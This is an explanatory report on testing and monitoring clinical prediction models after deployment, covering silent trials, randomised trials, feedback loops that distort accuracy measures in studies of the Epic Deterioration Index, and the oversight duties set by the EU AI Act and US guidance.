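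The team first suspected a difference in patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their blockages were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent evaluation of 711 kidneys. A test on old images would not have revealed the fault, which could have sent many healthy babies for unnecessary tests.

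But the silent evaluation did not test the target, because its label, like the one used in training, was whether surgeons had operated. If they operated on some babies who would have recovered anyway, the model learned to copy those decisions, and the silent evaluation counted the matching predictions as correct. To test the target, a hospital would have to collect another measure for the babies in the silent evaluation, such as how well each kidney worked a few years later.

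A silent evaluation elsewhere is a poor substitute for a local one. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that nobody should call a model "validated" without saying for whom and where. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Good results in Manchester would be of limited value to a hospital in London, because its patients and their underlying risk may differ. Good results for one use would likewise be of limited value for a new use in the same hospital. They add that a hospital that developed a model on a large sample of its own patients may not need data from elsewhere.

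Hospitals have little guidance on how to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the trials' methods and measures of success varied hugely. A vendor's statement that a product "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the vendor also says which label the trial used and which patients it included.

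### Testing whether the model helps

A model can pass every test so far and still do no good, because staff may ignore it or have no useful way to respond. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat a model like any other intervention and judge it by patients' outcomes. The strongest way to do this is a trial that randomises where staff see the model's output.

The MetroHealth trial of Epic's first sepsis model randomly assigned 598 adult emergency patients to standard care alone or with the model's alerts, which went to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

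But a successful trial doesn't show that a model predicts what its users think it does. At Michigan, the same model's predictions were no better than guessing when made before doctors had acted. The trial gave MetroHealth good reason to keep the alerts, but not to assume that a patient without one was safe.

The trial also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the faulty label. If the county tested FallAlert by counting falls recorded at its own hospital, it would again miss most injuries in the countryside. The visiting nurses might also encourage people to go to hospital after a fall, which would make successful visits look harmful. The randomised trial of a child-welfare tool in Colorado avoided this problem by counting hospital admissions for injuries, which the child-welfare agency doesn't control.

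### Who should pay?

Each evaluation in the sequence takes much more effort than the last. Writing down the target takes a few hours of staff time. Checking other measures takes an analyst, access to records and perhaps a survey. A trial can require more resources than a single organisation has. Suppose the county hopes to show that using FallAlert reduces the share of high-band residents injured in a year from 39% to 35%. A simple trial would need about 4,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but the county has only 2,000 in the high band.

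Public agencies may struggle even with the cheaper tests. Coston and colleagues warn in the same paper on validity that a comprehensive internal audit may cost too much for a public agency's analytics team. If every buyer has to pay for every test, small hospitals and counties will skip the tests or rely on the vendor's word.

The developer could reasonably be required to pay for testing the target, because it chose the label, has the training data and can spread the cost over all its customers. But it should not be the only one to run the tests, because it loses sales if its product fails. Buyers could require the developer to fund an independent evaluator and publish the results, including those for each group.

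A silent evaluation tests how the model behaves on the deployer's own patients and computer systems, so the deployer is better placed to run and pay for it. Small deployers could share analysts or ask the vendor to cover the cost as a condition of purchase. There is a good case for publicly funding large trials, because every hospital or agency that might use the model benefits from the results, including those that decide not to buy it.

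## What can monitoring catch after deployment?

A model can pass every test and still fail later, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Monitoring* means checking a model while it is in use. Once staff act on the model's scores, new records also reflect what staff did. Repeating the original accuracy tests on those records every month, which is the obvious way to monitor, can therefore make the model look better or worse than it is.

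### When helping patients makes a model look worse

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 100 of them would deteriorate if staff had no warning. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. In a silent evaluation, its *sensitivity*, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%, and its positive predictive value is 40% (80 of 200).

The hospital then shows the flags to ward staff, who prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations. The records now contain 60 deteriorations, 40 of them among flagged patients. Sensitivity falls to 67% (40 of 60) and positive predictive value to 20% (40 of 200), although the model flagged the same patients. If staff had prevented all 80, both figures would be zero.

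A failing model could leave the same records if only 60 patients were going to deteriorate, the model flagged 40 of them, and staff prevented none of the deteriorations. To tell the two situations apart, the hospital needs to know how many patients would have deteriorated without the flags.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose each flag instead summons a rapid response team, critical care staff who go to the bedside, and the hospital's label counts any visit from the team as a deterioration. The team visits 150 of the flagged patients, including all 80 who would have deteriorated, so the label counts 150 deteriorations. The team also has less time for the patients the model missed, and more of them die.

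| | Nobody sees the flags | Ward staff respond | Flags summon the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events among 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 150 |
| Recorded events among 800 other patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 75% |
| Deaths | 30 | 20 | 36 |

A hospital that monitored only accuracy would abandon the arrangement that saved ten lives and keep the one that cost six.

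### The Epic Deterioration Index

The Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used product, has a label of this kind. It gives hospital patients a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes, using 31 measures such as vital signs and laboratory results. According to The Hospitalist, it predicts whether a patient will have a rapid response team called, be transferred to intensive care, go into cardiopulmonary arrest or die. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Epic Deterioration Index* gives the time window as the next 6 to 18 hours.

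Staff decide whether the first two events happen, so the score partly predicts what staff will do. A patient who gets a visit from the team and recovers also counts as a positive case, so the American Organization for Nursing Leadership's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* oversimplifies when it says that the index predicts "whether a patient is likely to die".

In two studies of the index, the response to its alerts had opposite effects on these events. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* examined alerts that prompted nurses and doctors on four general medicine units to review a patient together. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that only one triggers alerts.

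HealthITAnalytics' *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk* reports that the study covered 9,938 patients and that alerts reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Escalations included team activations, transfers to intensive care and cardiopulmonary arrests, three of the four events in the label. The alerts therefore seem to have prevented some of the events that would have made the predictions look correct. Whether patients benefited depends on whether they still got the care they needed.

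At RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, the alerts went directly to rapid response teams. Activations among high-risk patients rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of hospital stays. Each activation is a positive label, so the share of high-risk stays with a recorded "deterioration" would tend to rise even if patients were no sicker. One hospital system counted fewer activations as a success and the other expected more of them, so neither could use the label alone to judge the tool.

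### Did the automatic alerts save lives?

The RWJBarnabas study, led by Thomas Nahass, appeared in NEJM AI in July 2026 and covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that in-hospital mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% before the alerts began to 18.6% afterwards. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes a committee that began work in February 2023, checked how often alerts fired and for whom, and adjusted them because they were too sensitive. Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that a score above 60 sends a message to the rapid response team's phones. The software blocks the message if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has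 had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

Deaths are much better evidence than accuracy on the label, because a team can't add to them just by answering an alert. But the headline 18% reduction is in the *odds* of death, after adjusting for patients' risk. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so some of the raw improvement probably came from differences between the patients treated before and after. Starting from a death rate of 23.1%, an 18% cut in the odds gives a rate of about 19.8%, or roughly 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, compared with 45 using the unadjusted figure.

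A before-and-after comparison of patients also can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of everything else that changed. According to the nursing organisation's report, RWJBarnabas had also introduced a sepsis alert and a review of patient deaths. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm", and the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts.

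The index also determines which patients count as high-risk, so if staff began treating patients earlier, some who would once have reached a score of 60 may never have entered the comparison. Counting only in-hospital deaths also leaves out people who die soon after going home or to a hospice.

The study supports the whole programme of alerts and fast responses, but provides little evidence of how well the index predicts. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared the index with five other warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The index did worse than the National Early Warning Score (AUROC 0.831), a simple points system that anyone can use. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*, an Epic spokesperson replied by citing other accuracy studies and hospitals where patients had done better, including RWJBarnabas.

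A mediocre predictor can still help patients, as with Epic's first sepsis model, so the comparison and the mortality result don't conflict. Such comparisons are hard to interpret if staff act on only one of the scores, because their response changes the recorded events. The score they act on may look worse if they prevent deteriorations, or better if their visits count as deteriorations.

### Monitoring when treatment responds to the score

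Statisticians have developed ways to check a model while doctors are acting on its predictions. Most of these methods use a *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control. As each patient's outcome arrives, the chart updates a running total of the differences between what the model predicted and what happened. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, which analysts set to keep false alarms rare.

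Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, considered a model that predicts patients' outcomes under standard care, without extra treatment. The simplest approach, monitoring only patients who got standard care, makes overall measures such as AUROC unreliable because most of these patients have low scores. Feng and colleagues instead check outcomes among standard-care patients with the same score, for example whether 30% of those with a score of 0.30 have the outcome.

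This works under either of two conditions. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounding and the comparison accounts for any other recorded facts that doctors used. Under the second, weaker condition, doctors may rely on unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

For example, suppose doctors treat the sickest of the patients who score 0.30. The true risk without treatment is 30% for the whole group but only 22% for those left untreated. Six months later, the rate among the untreated is 32%. If doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way, the gap is still eight points, so the true risk for the whole group has risen to 40% and the model now underestimates it. If doctors have started choosing differently, the true risk may still be 30%.

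The records can't show which of these has happened, and trust in a model changes with experience. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, too much trust could also delay the discovery that a model had deteriorated, because doctors treated nearly everyone with a high score and left few untreated patients to check. The team's monitoring method raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic when applied to a real model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A version the team retrained continually stayed well calibrated.

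A second paper compared several strategies. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where doctors can respond by booking a follow-up appointment. The strategies checked one of three things:

- whether average predictive values stayed above a set level
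- whether they did so in each chosen subgroup
- whether predictions had become too extreme in any subgroup

The researchers tested each strategy with ordinary records and with records from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up. They also tested a naive method that ignored the effect of treatment. In some simulations it raised an alarm first, partly because positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In others it was among the slowest. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting a real decline. But it can also react to small errors present from the start, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

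Randomly assigning follow-up sped up detection when the model went wrong for patients who got follow-up, but slowed it when the model went wrong for patients who did not. This was because random assignment left fewer patients without follow-up.

All these methods check predictions of the recorded outcome, so none of them can reveal a wrong target.

Treatment can also distort checks for fairness, as in the boys-only tutoring example. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a model trained to meet a fairness standard can fail it after deployment because decisions change the outcomes. The paper recommends training models to predict outcomes under a specified decision, such as no treatment.

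### What to record besides accuracy

The most important thing to track is the intended outcome, separately for each group and for people the model did not flag. For a deterioration alert, this could include deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they happen, and cardiac arrests among patients with low scores. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement also recommends tracking whether gaps between groups narrow. It warns that linking predictions to later events takes a lot of work.

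When users reject a model's suggestion, their overrides can reveal information the model lacks. But asking workers for reasons only when they disagree discourages disagreement, as call workers in Allegheny County found. An agency could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, whether or not the worker followed the score. A fall in overrides would then be easier to interpret.

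An insurer can use successful appeals to find decisions to investigate. It could also pay independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody contested.

Monitoring also has to detect new uses of a score. Feng and colleagues give the example of staff running a readmission model too early in a hospital stay, or on outpatients when its developers meant it for inpatients. Software logs can reveal such use if they record who opened a score, where and when. A hospital can also search its automated rules, reports and written policies for the score's name, and check whether another model uses it as an input.

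Some new uses of a score can't be identified from the software's logs. If a bed manager starts treating a low deterioration score as a reason to move someone out of intensive care, the logs may show only that the manager looked at it. That would repeat the asthma mistake, because the score may be low due to close observation, which the patient would lose by moving. A hospital is more likely to hear about such a use if it keeps a list of approved decisions for each score and regularly asks staff what they use the score for.

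Finally, a comparison group can show what would have happened without the tool. Hospitals have several ways to get one:

- **Random assignment.** NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a different warning system, based on nurses' record-keeping, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.
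- **Alerts that nobody receives.** In a study of 2,740 patients described in Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, software created alerts for all the patients but sent them to staff for only some. The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.
- **A staggered start.** *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* is a plan for a trial in which six hospital units begin using the Epic index at different times.
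- **Patients near the threshold.** The regression discontinuity study withheld nothing from anyone who would otherwise have triggered an alert.

Withholding alerts is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether they help. Once there is good evidence that they do, a hospital can still compare two alert thresholds or two ways of responding to alerts.

### How many hospitals check?

The best national figures for the United States come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed responses from 2,562 hospitals. About three-quarters used machine learning or other predictive models in their records systems. The table covers hospitals that used such models.

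| Check carried out | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for most or all models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias, for most or all models | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | not given | 58.1% |

According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals were asked about checks that use their own data. The figures are therefore more encouraging than if hospitals could count a vendor's tests. But hospitals report on themselves, and a hospital that has compared every score only with its original label can truthfully say yes to all three questions. Hospitals that don't know who developed their models will struggle to find out what the labels were, and the share of such hospitals rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year.

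Published studies have had a similar gap. Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, reviewed 44 studies of models in clinical use. Twelve did not evaluate clinical outcomes; these often reported measures such as positive predictive value instead. Among the 32 that did, outcomes improved in 16 of 19 studies of models that hospitals had built or adapted, but in 6 of 13 studies of off-the-shelf products. Most of the studies were observational, so the difference may have causes other than whether the model was off-the-shelf.

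Hospitals now have more AI to monitor. In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks, and 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

### Who has to monitor, and who can stop a tool?

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents. These duties have the same postponed start dates as the Act's rules on instructions.

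The duty to suspend use is the strongest part of Article 26. The duty to monitor is weaker because it relies on the provider's instructions. If these describe performance only on the original label, a deployer could follow them closely without ever measuring the intended outcome. Keeping logs doesn't solve this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data from a system's ordinary operation can support claims about how well it works. A log of 10,000 alerts and the time staff took to open each one may prove that a hospital followed its procedure without showing whether any patient benefited.

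American hospitals have guidance instead of a comparable general law. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals set up a governance structure for AI, monitor the quality of AI tools after deployment, assess risks and bias, and report safety problems confidentially. They also recommended closer monitoring of tools that affect clinical decisions. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

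Vendors have fewer incentives to look for faults after a sale. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, which focuses on radiology, suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. This would help small hospitals without data scientists, but a vendor usually can't see how staff interpret a score or what else they use it for.

A nurse can disregard one alert from a tool, a hospital can switch off all of its alerts, and the vendor can withdraw it. Regulators can intervene if the tool falls under their authority. The hospital or agency usually has to act first, and it can act faster if it has named who can decide to stop the tool and, like Amsterdam with Smart Check, set the conditions for doing so in advance.

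*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) calls for a plan to remove a system safely if it fails or its vendor goes out of business. Staff may have come to rely on the system's alerts and reduced their own checks, so a hospital may need to restore those checks before removing the system. The hospital can also switch off the alerts but leave the model running, to measure how well it predicts when nobody responds. For systems that keep changing and can't be monitored, the paper also suggests licences that expire unless the system passes a new evaluation.
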